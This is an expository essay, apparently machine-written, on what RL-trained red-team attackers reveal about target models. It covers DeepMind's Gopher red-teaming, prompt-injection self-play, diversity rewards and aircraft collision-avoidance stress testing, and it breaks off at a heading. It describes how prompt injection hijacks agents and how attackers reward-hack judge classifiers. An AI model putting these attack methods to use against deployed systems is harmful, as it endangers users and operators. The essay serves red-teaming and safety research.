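# What a Trained Attacker's Strategies Reveal About the Model It Attacks

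## What a trained attacker is and what its habits can reveal

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, in order to find its weaknesses before someone with worse intentions does. With AI models, people at first did this work by hand, writing inputs that might make a model give dangerous advice or ignore its instructions. Researchers now also give the work to other AI models. Some of them use reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model tries things out and whatever earns a reward becomes more likely. One model, the attacker, earns its reward when another model, the target, fails. (Papers also call the attacker a red-teamer, an adversary or an investigator, and the target a defender or a victim.)

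After enough of this training, an attacker usually settles on a few strategies, or ways of attacking that many differently worded attacks share. These strategies sometimes show where the target is weak, but they can also be badly misleading, because they may reflect habits the attacker had before the training or weak spots in the automatic scorer that rewarded it. Systems as different as aircraft software, Go programs and chat assistants all raise the question of whether anyone can separate these influences and so learn where and why the target fails.

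### The training loop

In each pass through the loop, the attacker writes an attack, the target answers it, and a judge, which is a program or another model, scores the answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker so that attacks like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This adjustment changes the attacker's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its outputs in each situation.

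Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran the loop at Microsoft. In each pass, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 forbidden behaviours, 1,536 in all. The target, a small open model, answered every one, and a classifier scored each attack 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. This score was the only reward. The algorithm then turned each score into a training weight by subtracting the mean score of the 16 attacks for that behaviour and dividing by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A lone success gets nearly +4. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that behaviour.

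So an attacker learns only from attacks that happen to succeed. If it never tries a strategy early in training, or tries it a few times without success, the trained attacker may never use it, even if the target is very vulnerable to it.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a much larger version of the loop at OpenAI. Much of the attacker's work is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, email or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Each round starts with a task, a target from a pool of models, a harmful goal and one place where the attacker may insert text. The attacker can test drafts on the target before it submits a final version. A validity check gives zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider could not reach. A valid attack goes into the allowed place, and the target resumes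 its task. The attacker earns reward for hijacking the target, the target earns reward for resisting and finishing its task, and the algorithm updates both. In this setup, called self-play, the target's weak spots change while the attacker is looking for them.

### Three ways of reading the attacks

The most direct way to study a trained attacker's attacks is to sort them into groups. People can do this by reading them, or a program can turn each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and then look for clusters. Clustering can find groups that nobody thought of in advance, but it may group attacks by topic when the analyst wants to compare methods. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem when their attacker repeated one stylistic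 pattern with different subjects. They addressed it by subtracting from each embedding the part that encoded the attack's goal. They also tried an earlier method that rewards novelty, and found that its attacks scored as varied on numerical measures but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

Software can also extract the strategies. A language model reads the attacks and writes a name and description for each method it finds, or the attacker picks from a list of named methods as it works. People can then discuss and reuse these methods, though a fluent description of an attack may leave out the feature that made it work.

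The last approach looks inside the network. Researchers can record activations from the attacker or the target and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from them what the network represents at that point. This can get closer to a cause than sorting can, but it requires access to the model's internals, and a network may represent something without using it.

All three approaches aim to find the target's failure structure, meaning which kinds of input make it fail, how often, and what cause those failures share. A claim about failure structure has to cover all of these. The kind of input needs a description clear enough that a stranger could use it to sort new attacks. The rate needs a denominator, because "attack success rate" can mean a share of attempts or a share of goals. In one of Tava's runs, the first attack succeeded on 50% of the goals kept out of training, but with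 eight attacks per goal, at least one succeeded on 100% of them. The cause is the hardest part to supply, and many published findings don't include it.

### What a strategy's frequency is made of

The first number an analyst usually sees is how often the attacker uses each strategy. A short derivation shows what determines this frequency.

Write x for an attack and p₀(x) for the probability that the untrained attacker, the same model before reinforcement learning, produces it. Let r(x) be the average score that the judge gives it. Training seeks a policy p that earns a high average reward without moving far from p₀. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all attacks of p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)), with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as p puts weight on attacks that p₀ seldom produces. A weight b sets the price of distance,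 so the quantity to maximise is

Σ p(x) r(x) − b Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)),

on condition that the probabilities sum to 1. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes a few lines. Add the condition with a multiplier λ, differentiate with respect to p(x), and set the result to zero:

r(x) − b (log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log p(x) = log p₀(x) + r(x)/b + a constant. Exponentiate both sides, let Z be the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the best policy is

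p(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well as p. For any policy q, the objective equals b times (log Z − KL(q‖p)), where KL is the divergence, which is zero only when q is p. Physicists call p the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it again in the 2000s, and, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), research on language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues for a Bayesian reading of p, with p₀ as the prior, and Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) use this reading to train attackers in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*.

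The reward r(x) is the judge's score averaged over the answers the target might give, so it depends on both the judge and the target. A strategy's frequency therefore depends on the target's weakness, but also on the attacker's prior habits and the judge's scoring, which are not facts about the target.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives how starting probabilities, rewards and b determine the relative probability of two attacks after training. The log of their probability ratio after training equals the log of their ratio before training, plus the difference in reward divided by b. If two attacks earn the same reward, their ratio does not change, whatever the value of b. An attack that was fifteen times more common than another at the start is still fifteen times more common at the end, and the difference reveals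 nothing about the target. When b is small, however, even a slight difference in reward can change the ratio enormously. If two attacks start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.1 and b = 0.001, a value the paper describes as commonly used, the better attack ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

### A worked example

Suppose the untrained attacker uses strategy A in 20% of its attacks and strategy B in 2%. The judge records a success for A 50% of the time, for B 80% of the time, and for the remaining 78% of attacks 5% of the time. Suppose also that every attack within a strategy has the same probability of working, with the randomness coming from the target's answers. With b = 0.2, A's weight before normalising is 0.20 × exp(2.5), or about 2.44. B's is 0.02 × exp(4), about 1.09, and the rest have a combined weight of 0.78 × exp(0.25), about 1.00. Dividing each weight by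 their sum, Z ≈ 4.53, gives the shares in the table.

| | Untrained share | Success rate | Trained share, b = 0.2 | Trained share, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 20% | 50% | 54% | 2% |
| Strategy B | 2% | 80% | 24% | 98% |
| All other attacks | 78% | 5% | 22% | about 0.001% |

An analyst who saw only the attacker trained with b = 0.2 would wrongly conclude that A is the target's main weakness. A is the weaker strategy, and it is more common only because it had a tenfold head start. With b = 0.05, the other strategy becomes more common, even though the target hasn't changed. The order flips where the reward gap equals b times the log of the head start, which is at b = 0.3 / log 10, or about 0.13.

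We can undo the mixing by comparing the trained attacker with the untrained one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) rearranges the formula as r(x) = b log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + b log Z. With b = 0.2, A's share grew by a factor of 2.69, whose log is 0.99, and B's grew by a factor of 12.05, whose log is 2.49. The difference between the logs is 1.5, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives 0.3, the gap between success rates of 80% and 50%. Z cancels in the subtraction, so this method recovers the differences between rewards but not their absolute levels. Z also differs between attack goals, so the comparison holds only between strategies that pursue the same goal.

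The estimate is less reliable for rare strategies. A thousand samples from the untrained attacker would contain only about twenty of B, and chance variation in that count alone would cause an error of roughly 0.04 in the recovered gap. If a strategy starts at one attack in ten thousand, an analyst would need a very large sample to measure its starting share at all.

The assumption about chance matters. Suppose instead that each individual attack either always works or always fails, and that half of A's wordings and 80% of B's always work. With b = 0.2, the ideal attacker then uses A 63% of the time and B only 10%. Lowering b does not help B, since the shares approach 65% and 10% as b approaches zero. Dymetman explains why: with rewards of 0 or 1, the ideal limit is the untrained attacker restricted to its successful attacks, which keep their old proportions. Growth factors can still be used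 to compare the strategies' success rates. B's share grew fivefold and A's about threefold, and the ratio between those factors is close to 1.6, which is 80% divided by 50%. But applying the formula to whole strategies would give a gap in success rates of 0.09, when the true gap is 0.3. Sending the same attack to the target several times is enough to find out whether its outcome depends on chance.

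### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a finished optimisation, but real training stops well before that. Tava used b = 0.005. At that value, B would outnumber A by a factor of about 10²⁵ in the first version of the example, and an attacker at the optimum would hardly ever waste an attempt. After 24 updates, however, Tava's attackers succeeded in only 53% to 84% of their attempts on goals kept out of training. The algorithm also divides each score by the spread within its group, which changes the effective value of b from one goal to another, so the nominal value is a poor guide to the exchange rate the attacker actually faced. It is therefore safer to report the ranking of growth factors than a recovered reward gap.

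Training can also err in the opposite direction. A network of limited capacity cannot reproduce the ideal policy exactly, and Dymetman argues that a small b then pushes it onto a handful of successful outputs. In a toy calculation with five possible outputs, three of them successes, one candidate policy keeps its successes close to the ideal proportions but fails 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and fails 2% of the time. Once b is small enough, the second policy scores better on the objective. Tava measured the resulting loss of variety, here called narrowing, in repeated runs. Narrowing can make a strategy look like the target's one major weakness when it was only slightly more reliable than the others.

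The judge also matters, because r in the formula is the judge's score, which is different from harm. Beutel and colleagues trained one attacker with plain reinforcement learning, using a general classifier of unsafe text as the reward. It succeeded in 96% of its attacks, against 1% for the untrained attacker, while the average distance between its attacks fell from 0.24 to 0.02. When the researchers instead scored the same attacker by whether the target had done the specific thing each goal named, its success rate was 0. The attacker had learned to reliably make the target produce text that the classifier flagged, and had ignored the goals. This reveals something about the target, but much less than a reader might infer from the 96% success rate.

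Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem from their work at NVIDIA in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. When they trained an attacker on a single goal with one fixed detector program as judge, it produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking, in which an attack satisfies the scoring program without causing the failure the program is supposed to detect. They had fewer such problems when one model wrote a scoring rubric for each goal and another model applied it. They then used detector programs to test the resulting attackers on new goals. A detector can miss a success that takes an unexpected form, or count a refusal in unfamiliar words as a success. On some of these goals, both trained and untrained attackers scored exactly zero because the automatically written instructions no longer matched what the detector was checking, not because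 the target was especially strong.

Tava does not settle why some attacks in the Microsoft runs kept succeeding more often than others. The cause could be the judge, the target or the content of the attacks. To find out, Tava proposes using a second judge with a human audit and rescoring the same attacks against another target.

### Five tests of generality

Researchers can resolve most of these doubts by changing one part of the experiment and checking whether the finding still holds. Five changes matter for the cases that follow: another training run, another attacker, another target, a later version of the target, and a repaired target.

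An attacker's early successes steer the rest of its training, so luck can affect the result considerably, and a strategy seen in only one run may be an accident. Training the attacker again with the same models and settings shows how much luck mattered. Beutel and colleagues trained three copies of each attacker, and for the method that rewards novelty, the average success rate was 0.69 with a spread of 0.42.

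A different attacker starts with a different p₀. If a strategy becomes more common during training in two unrelated attackers that started with different shares of it, the habits of either one are a poor explanation for the increase. However, language models learn from much of the same text, so two attackers may share a habit. It is still necessary to compare each attacker with its own untrained version.

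The test researchers run most often is to try an attack on a target it was not developed on. Success there is called transfer. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which fits the idea that the attacker had found weaknesses specific to particular models. They also report that attackers trained without any updates to the target did well mainly against the target they had trained on. Failure to transfer limits a finding to one model but does not refute it. Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because if the same judge scored both experiments, the attack may be exploiting a weakness in the judge rather than in the targets.

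Running the same attacks on a later version of the target shows whether a weakness belongs to a line of models or to one release. Wallace and colleagues instead replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against older models, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier members of the GPT-5 series. Developers change many things between releases, so we can't tell from a lower rate on the newer model which change was responsible.

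Repairing the target is the most demanding test of a diagnosis, because it can show that the supposed cause is wrong. Someone trains the target to resist a strategy, or removes the feature thought to explain the failures, and changes as little else as possible. If the diagnosis is right, attacks that share the cause should all fail after the repair, including wordings not used in it, and unrelated attacks should still work. If only the wordings used in the repair stop working, the target has memorised some examples and the cause remains. Self-play continually makes repairs of this kind. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip as the target learned to resist one approach, then recover as the attacker found another.

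## DeepMind's 2022 red-teamer: clustering the questions that worked

DeepMind's *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) was an early attempt to learn about a chatbot by sorting the attacks that had worked on it. Earlier testing had relied on paid people, and their cost limited how many failures they could find. DeepMind instead used two copies of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. One copy wrote questions and the other answered them as a chatbot, given a hand-written prompt that described it as respectful, polite and inclusive.

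At first the attacker had no special training. The researchers asked it to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled until they had 500,000 different questions. To judge the replies, they trained a smaller version of Gopher on conversations between chatbots and people paid to provoke them. This model estimated the probability that each reply was offensive, and a question succeeded if the probability was at least 0.5. Of the 500,000 questions, 18,444 succeeded, or 3.7%.

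### From successful questions to named failures

To make sense of the 18,444 questions, the researchers first turned each one into an embedding by averaging the lists of numbers that FastText, a published tool, supplies for the words in it.

They then used k-means clustering to sort the embeddings into 100 groups. The algorithm starts with 100 points called centres and assigns each question to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its questions' embeddings, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the embeddings and their centres, Σ‖vᵢ − cᵢ‖², where vᵢ is the embedding of question i and cᵢ is the centre of its group. The final groups can depend on where the centres start.

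In the last step, a person reads samples from each group and names what they have in common. Perez and colleagues print examples from three groups. Questions in the first invite the chatbot to imagine acting without rules, consequences or witnesses. Those in the second are about its biggest mistakes and most embarrassing moments, and those in the third are about its favourite things, including its favourite swear word and its favourite thing about the questioner's body. The researchers concluded that the chatbot went along with dubious premises and answered some personal questions in a sexual or vulgar way. They suggested giving it more examples of a speaker who rejects a premise or declines to answer.

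A separate analysis of the replies came closer to identifying a cause. The researchers listed the 100 noun phrases that gave a reply the highest probability of being judged offensive. One phrase led them to a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training text, so the chatbot had very likely memorised it. Developers could delete such text before training the next model. Perez and colleagues also proposed blocking certain phrases and training the chatbot against its own bad replies, but they tested none of these repairs.

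In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) asked Irving, who supervised the project, what it had taught the team about language models. Irving mainly answered that failures are not too hard to find this way. When Filan asked how Gopher represents the world, Irving had no great answer, partly because it was hard to separate the paper's lessons from those of a year or two of using the model.

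### The attacker that kept asking about invisibility

All 100 groups came from the untrained attacker. The team also trained attackers by reinforcement learning, but did not cluster the questions those attackers produced. To train each one, the team first fine-tuned it on questions that had already succeeded, then rewarded it for new successes and penalised it for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty has weight α and the reward has weight 1 − α.

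The table shows what happened at each strength. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a higher score means less variety.

| Who wrote the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned attacker | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
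| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At α = 0.4, the attacker did slightly better than the paid people, and its questions were only a little less varied. Lowering the penalty to 0.35 doubled its success rate but made its questions far more alike. At 0.3, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", and it typically asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

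The formula for the ideal policy in the previous section helps to explain why such small changes matter. The ratio α/(1 − α) corresponds to b, so b is about 0.67 at the strongest penalty and 0.43 at the weakest. The reward for a reply with offensiveness score s was −log(1 − s), so the formula multiplies a question's starting probability by (1 − s) to the power −1/b. Suppose two questions start out equally common, but replies to one always score 0.9 and replies to the other always score 0.5. The higher-scoring question ends up about 11 times as common at α = 0.4 and about 43 times as common at α = 0.3. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, so these factors are only a rough guide.

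The convergence seems to reflect a weakness in the chatbot. Even if all of the 22% of questions without the word "invisible" succeeded, the questions with it must have succeeded at least 26% of the time to account for the other 20.3 percentage points of the overall success rate. If none of the questions without it succeeded, that figure would be 54%. Even 26% is seven times the untrained attacker's average. The weakness is also easy to see in the printed replies. When the untrained attacker asked which superpower it would like, the chatbot chose invisibility so that it could spy on people or get away with things. The judge flagged 46.3% of the replies that mentioned invisibility, although a joke about spying is much milder than some of the insults it also flagged.

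Questions about being invisible may work because they raise the idea of acting unseen, or because they ask the chatbot to imagine an unusual situation of any kind. Perez and colleagues print one especially striking success for each of the three penalty strengths, and all three are hypothetical questions unrelated to invisibility. If the hypothetical form is the cause, teaching the chatbot to answer questions about invisibility well would leave most of the problem in place. The researchers could have checked this by changing one element of the question at a time, but they report no such test.

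The attacker's habits also played a part. A question about becoming invisible appears in the first of the printed groups, so the attacker was asking it before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on successful questions probably made it more common. The paper doesn't report how common it was at either stage, so we can't calculate any increase.

A small replication shows how much the starting data can matter. In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, to attack a chatbot called BlenderBot. An attacker that started from one set of successful questions succeeded 69% of the time, but 83% of its lines contained the same sexually explicit word, which was already frequent in its starting data. Another attacker, with the same target and judge but different starting data, succeeded only 4% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues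 warn that the more successful attacker was no use for finding other kinds of failure, such as racial prejudice.

DeepMind's most successful attacker has the same limitation. A developer who read only its questions would learn little about the vulgar answers that the untrained attacker had drawn from the chatbot with questions about embarrassment or favourite things. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such narrowing affects a target trained on the attacks that an attacker finds. It compared two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small open model. PISmith succeeded in 69% of its attempts during training and RL-Hammer in 33%. Yet the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks still succeeded 47.5% of the time against the target trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this partly to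 attackers repeatedly exploiting a single weakness.

### Choices that shape the groups

A clustering also depends on choices unrelated to the target. Averaging word vectors, as DeepMind did, ignores word order. It also gives every word the same weight, so replacing one word in a ten-word question moves the embedding by only a tenth of the distance between the two words. If the method of attack depends on one or two words, the other words will usually determine which group the question falls into. The third printed group looks like an example. All four questions contain the word "favourite", but one just asks for a favourite song lyric, and it is hard to see what weakness it shares with the question about the questioner's body.

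The researchers also had to choose the number of groups, because k-means doesn't determine it. Adding a centre never increases the lowest possible total distance, which reaches zero when every question has its own centre, so minimising that total can't be used to choose the number. Perez and colleagues don't explain why they chose 100, or about 184 questions per group. Too few groups merge separate weaknesses, while too many make one weakness look like several. If the team had sorted the questions from the α = 0.3 attacker into 100 groups, variations on the invisibility question would probably have filled dozens of them.

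A more serious problem is that the team clustered only the successes, so a cluster's size depends both on how often the attacker asked that kind of question and on how often the chatbot failed on it. To separate the two, we would need to assign the other 481,556 questions to their nearest cluster centres and calculate each cluster's success rate. The phrase analysis does give such rates, so it is more informative about the chatbot than the clusters are.

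*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) separates topics from tactics by placing each attack in a grid, with the type of harm on one axis and the style of attack on the other. Styles and harms can be combined in many ways. Anthropic's map of the attacks that people wrote for a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues lacks this separation. Its labels include drugs, identity theft and misinformation, and almost none of them describe how an attack works. Such a map is useful for deciding which subjects need attention, but it offers little help in explaining why the attacks succeed.

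Finally, someone has to name the groups, and several names may fit. DeepMind's researchers described their first group as questions with dubious premises. "Hypothetical questions" or "freedom from consequences" would fit the printed examples just as well, but each name suggests a different repair. Researchers could test the names by giving them to a second reader and seeing whether that person sorts new questions the same way.

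### Rewarding attackers for variety

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a strong penalty keeps an attacker varied but also holds it close to the model it started from, which may be bad at attacking. The paper instead adds a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones in wording and in embedding. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on the meaning of past attacks encourage variety at first but work less well as training goes on.

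Beutel and colleagues tried a more elaborate version at OpenAI, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. They gave the attacker a goal and an example attack, then had it make five attempts in a row at that goal. They rewarded it for staying fairly close to the example. From the second attempt on, part of its reward was 1 minus the similarity between the new attack and the most similar earlier one. (Transluce's later investigators compare new attacks with the strategies of previously trained attackers instead.) In one version, the researchers compared only the style of the attacks, with the goal removed from the embeddings. They also penalised length, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

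The table gives averages over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. A general classifier of unsafe text determined which attempts counted as successes, and style variety is the average distance between attacks after removing the goal.

| Attacker | Success rate | Style variety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward from 2024 | 69% | 0.21 |
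| Goals and examples, one attempt | 89% | 0.31 |
| The same, with a reward for any difference | 86% | 0.38 |
| The same, with a reward for difference in style | 79% | 0.48 |

Success fell from 96% to 79% while style variety rose almost tenfold. More than half of that increase came before the researchers added any reward for differing from earlier attempts. In another experiment, with one run per setting, they traced most of this early increase to the reward for staying close to the example. Each goal had its own example, which made it harder for the attacker to settle on one attack for every goal.

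The results were weaker for prompt injection. Style variety was 0.56 with single attempts, 0.50 with a reward for any difference, and 0.62 with a reward for difference in style. Runs varied by as much as 0.15, so these differences could easily be chance. In the printed samples, the style-rewarded attacker often makes much the same request each time and changes only the slang or the sign-off. According to He and colleagues, this is a general problem with rewards based on wording or embedding distance, since an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing a single strategy. They instead break successful attacks down into a small set of recurring components and give extra reward for a success that the known components can't account for.

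Beutel and colleagues also used the stricter test, which checks whether the target did what each goal asked for. Plain reinforcement learning had scored zero on it. The attacker that made single attempts succeeded 15% of the time, but both versions with a reward for difference succeeded only 3% of the time. Most of the varied successes from those two versions were therefore different ways of getting the target to write something the general classifier would flag, regardless of the goal.

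## Aircraft collision avoidance: sorting simulated failures with decision trees

Engineers testing aircraft software had to group its failures several years before DeepMind clustered its chatbot's failures. The engineers had much better data because a simulator recorded dozens of measurements for every second of each failure, and the distance between two aircraft determined whether a failure had happened.

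The target was ACAS X, which warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing it to replace TCAS, which large airliners have carried since the 1990s. TCAS follows hand-written rules, while ACAS X looks up the current situation in a table that scores each possible instruction. Its designers computed the table by working backwards from possible collisions, as Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

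In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues attacked prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still changing the design. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### Rewarding the attacker for likely failures

The attacker controls what the simulated pilots do of their own accord. A pilot carries on as before for five seconds after the first instruction from ACAS X, or three seconds after a later one, and then obeys perfectly. The sensors have no noise, so every failure must come from how the aircraft move.

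The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and the researchers couldn't see its internal state. Their attacker therefore controls the encounter only by choosing random seeds, the numbers that fix what a random-number generator will produce. It picks one seed for each second of the encounter, and that seed determines the pilots' next manoeuvres. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter.

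The attacker uses Monte Carlo tree search, a form of reinforcement learning, to find a good list of seeds. On each pass, it begins with seeds it has tried before, favouring those with a high average reward and those it has seldom used. It then adds a new seed, picks the rest at random, and updates the averages with the result. The search starts over for every encounter, so this attacker doesn't develop lasting tendencies the way a trained language model does.

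If the attacker were rewarded only for causing failures, it would find many that hardly matter. For example, a car can always crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues wanted to find the most likely failures, so they included probability in the reward. At each step, the attacker receives log p(x | s), where x is the pilots' manoeuvre, s is the current situation, and p is the probability density under a model of air traffic. At the end, it receives a constant if the aircraft nearly collided. Otherwise it receives −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

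A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the total reward rises with the probability density of the whole encounter. If the constant is zero, a near collision with a density of 10⁻¹⁸ earns a reward of about −41 and one with a density of 10⁻⁹ earns about −21, so training favors the second. If the program measures d in feet, an encounter in which the aircraft miss each other by 300 feet loses 300 points and scores worse than either. Because the penalty shrinks as the miss distance shrinks, it also guides the attacker toward a failure long before it causes one.

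This reward is closely related to the formula for the ideal policy in the first section. With b = 1, that policy's most probable attack maximises log p₀(x) + r(x), and the aircraft attacker searches for the same maximum. In the formula p₀ represents the untrained attacker's habits, but here it represents how pilots fly, as estimated from radar records. Katz and colleagues say that the traffic models of this generation drew on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Favouring common manoeuvres therefore makes the results more relevant to real flights.

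The estimate of likelihood covers only what happens after the encounter begins, though, and the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble. For one failure, they could not tell whether aircraft would normally reach those positions. The simulator also leaves out the early traffic alerts that ACAS X gives pilots, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft seem more likely than they are.

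### What the searches found

The table shows the four main experiments by Lee and colleagues. A pass is one simulated encounter from start to finish.

| Search | Starting situations | Passes for each | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 2,000 | 18, from 18 starts |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 1,000 | 25, from 25 starts |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28, from 10 starts |
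| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39, from 22 starts |

In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time. The rates in the table are not accident rates, because the attacker was trying to cause failures. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that a starting situation is safe.

The researchers sorted the two-aircraft failures by hand and found that few had a single cause. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued an instruction but before the pilot began to obey it. A pilot told to climb while above the other aircraft might then start climbing from below it. Other failures involved fast turns, sudden dives or climbs towards the other aircraft, or a pilot who first moved against the instruction, although ACAS X handled most pilots who did this.

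The three-aircraft search produced the clearest diagnosis. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In some of the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they drew closer together without gaining vertical separation. The attacker found this flaw independently, but the developers already knew of it, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. The diagnosis identifies a specific part of the design that the teams could repair.

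### Using the older system as a baseline

Some near collisions reveal little about ACAS X because no system could have prevented them. Differential stress testing therefore runs two simulations side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The attacker gets a reward when ACAS X fails and loses the same amount when TCAS fails. It also gets smaller rewards for bringing the aircraft closer together in the ACAS X simulation and keeping them farther apart in the TCAS simulation, and it still gets more reward for likely manoeuvres. If TCAS prevents a near collision that ACAS X doesn't, the failure was probably avoidable.

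The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the same seed can produce different manoeuvres in the two simulations once the systems give different instructions. Part of the difference in outcome may come from the pilots. The researchers could have checked this by replaying the later manoeuvres from one simulation in the other, where the instructions allowed it.

The failures specific to ACAS X pointed to a trade-off in its design. It often waits longer than TCAS before giving an instruction, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one encounter, where an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, TCAS warned both pilots early enough but ACAS X did not.

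When the researchers swapped the two systems, they found failures in which TCAS reversed its own instructions. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times because each response came too late. Lee and colleagues suspect that ACAS X did better in these cases partly because it tracks altitude more accurately, but they did not test this by giving TCAS the better tracking method.

Lee and colleagues describe the rise from 28 failures to 39 as a 39% increase. But the ten best encounters from each start could all count, so many of the failures are probably variations on one another. The number of starts that led to a failure is a better guide, and it was 22 for TCAS and 10 for ACAS X. This fits the much larger random simulations they cite, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%.

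### Sorting the failures automatically

Sorting by hand was routine in this field but became too slow and expensive as datasets grew. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) automates it with a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. In an ordinary tree, each test compares one number with a threshold. Here, a test can be a short logical statement about the whole flight record. A grammar, a set of rules for combining measurements and logical terms, ensures that every statement makes sense.

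The first question in the paper's illustrative tree is whether an instruction is active while the pilot is responding. The program checks each second of the record, and the encounter takes the "yes" branch if both are true in any one second. For example, an encounter with an instruction at 20 seconds and a response at 25 seconds takes the "yes" branch, while one that ends before the pilot responds takes the "no" branch. The next question on the "yes" branch is whether the vertical rate stays below a certain value throughout. Each branch eventually ends in a group, which is described by the answers that led to it. The program can translate the description into English by looking up a phrase for each symbol.

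To choose a question, the program generates many candidates, scores them, and recombines parts of the best ones. Short questions that separate failures from safe encounters score best. The program measures separation with Gini impurity, which is 2f(1 − f) for a group in which a fraction f of the encounters are failures. The impurity is zero when all the encounters in a group have the same outcome.

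Suppose 100 encounters include 40 failures. One question divides them into two groups of 50, with 35 failures in one and 5 in the other. The impurities are 0.42 and 0.18, or 0.60 in total. A question that put 20 failures in each group would have a total impurity of 0.96, so the first question is better.

The paper's formula adds the two impurities without weighting them by group size, so it can favor questions that split off a very small group. A question that separated just two failures from the other 98 encounters would score 0.47, better than the useful question above. This may be why one of the published groups contains only two encounters.

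Lee and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 simulated encounters, 863 of which were near mid-air collisions. They cut each record off five seconds before the closest approach. Otherwise, the tree's best first question would have been whether the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Unlike DeepMind's clusters, the tree also had the 9,137 safe encounters for comparison, so a manoeuvre that is common in all encounters doesn't look like a cause of failure.

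Using at most four questions per encounter, the trees classified an average of 96.7% of encounters correctly over 20 runs. Calling every encounter safe would be right 91.4% of the time, so the results for the failure groups are more informative. These groups captured 89% of the near collisions, and 77% of the encounters in them were near collisions. The researchers built the trees from the entire dataset, so these figures measure how well the trees fit the data used to build them. They tested the method on unseen examples only with a separate dataset of sign-language gestures, where it recognised 96% correctly. The accuracy was repeatable across the 20 runs, but the paper does not report whether the same groups appeared each time.

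### Comparison with the experts' groups

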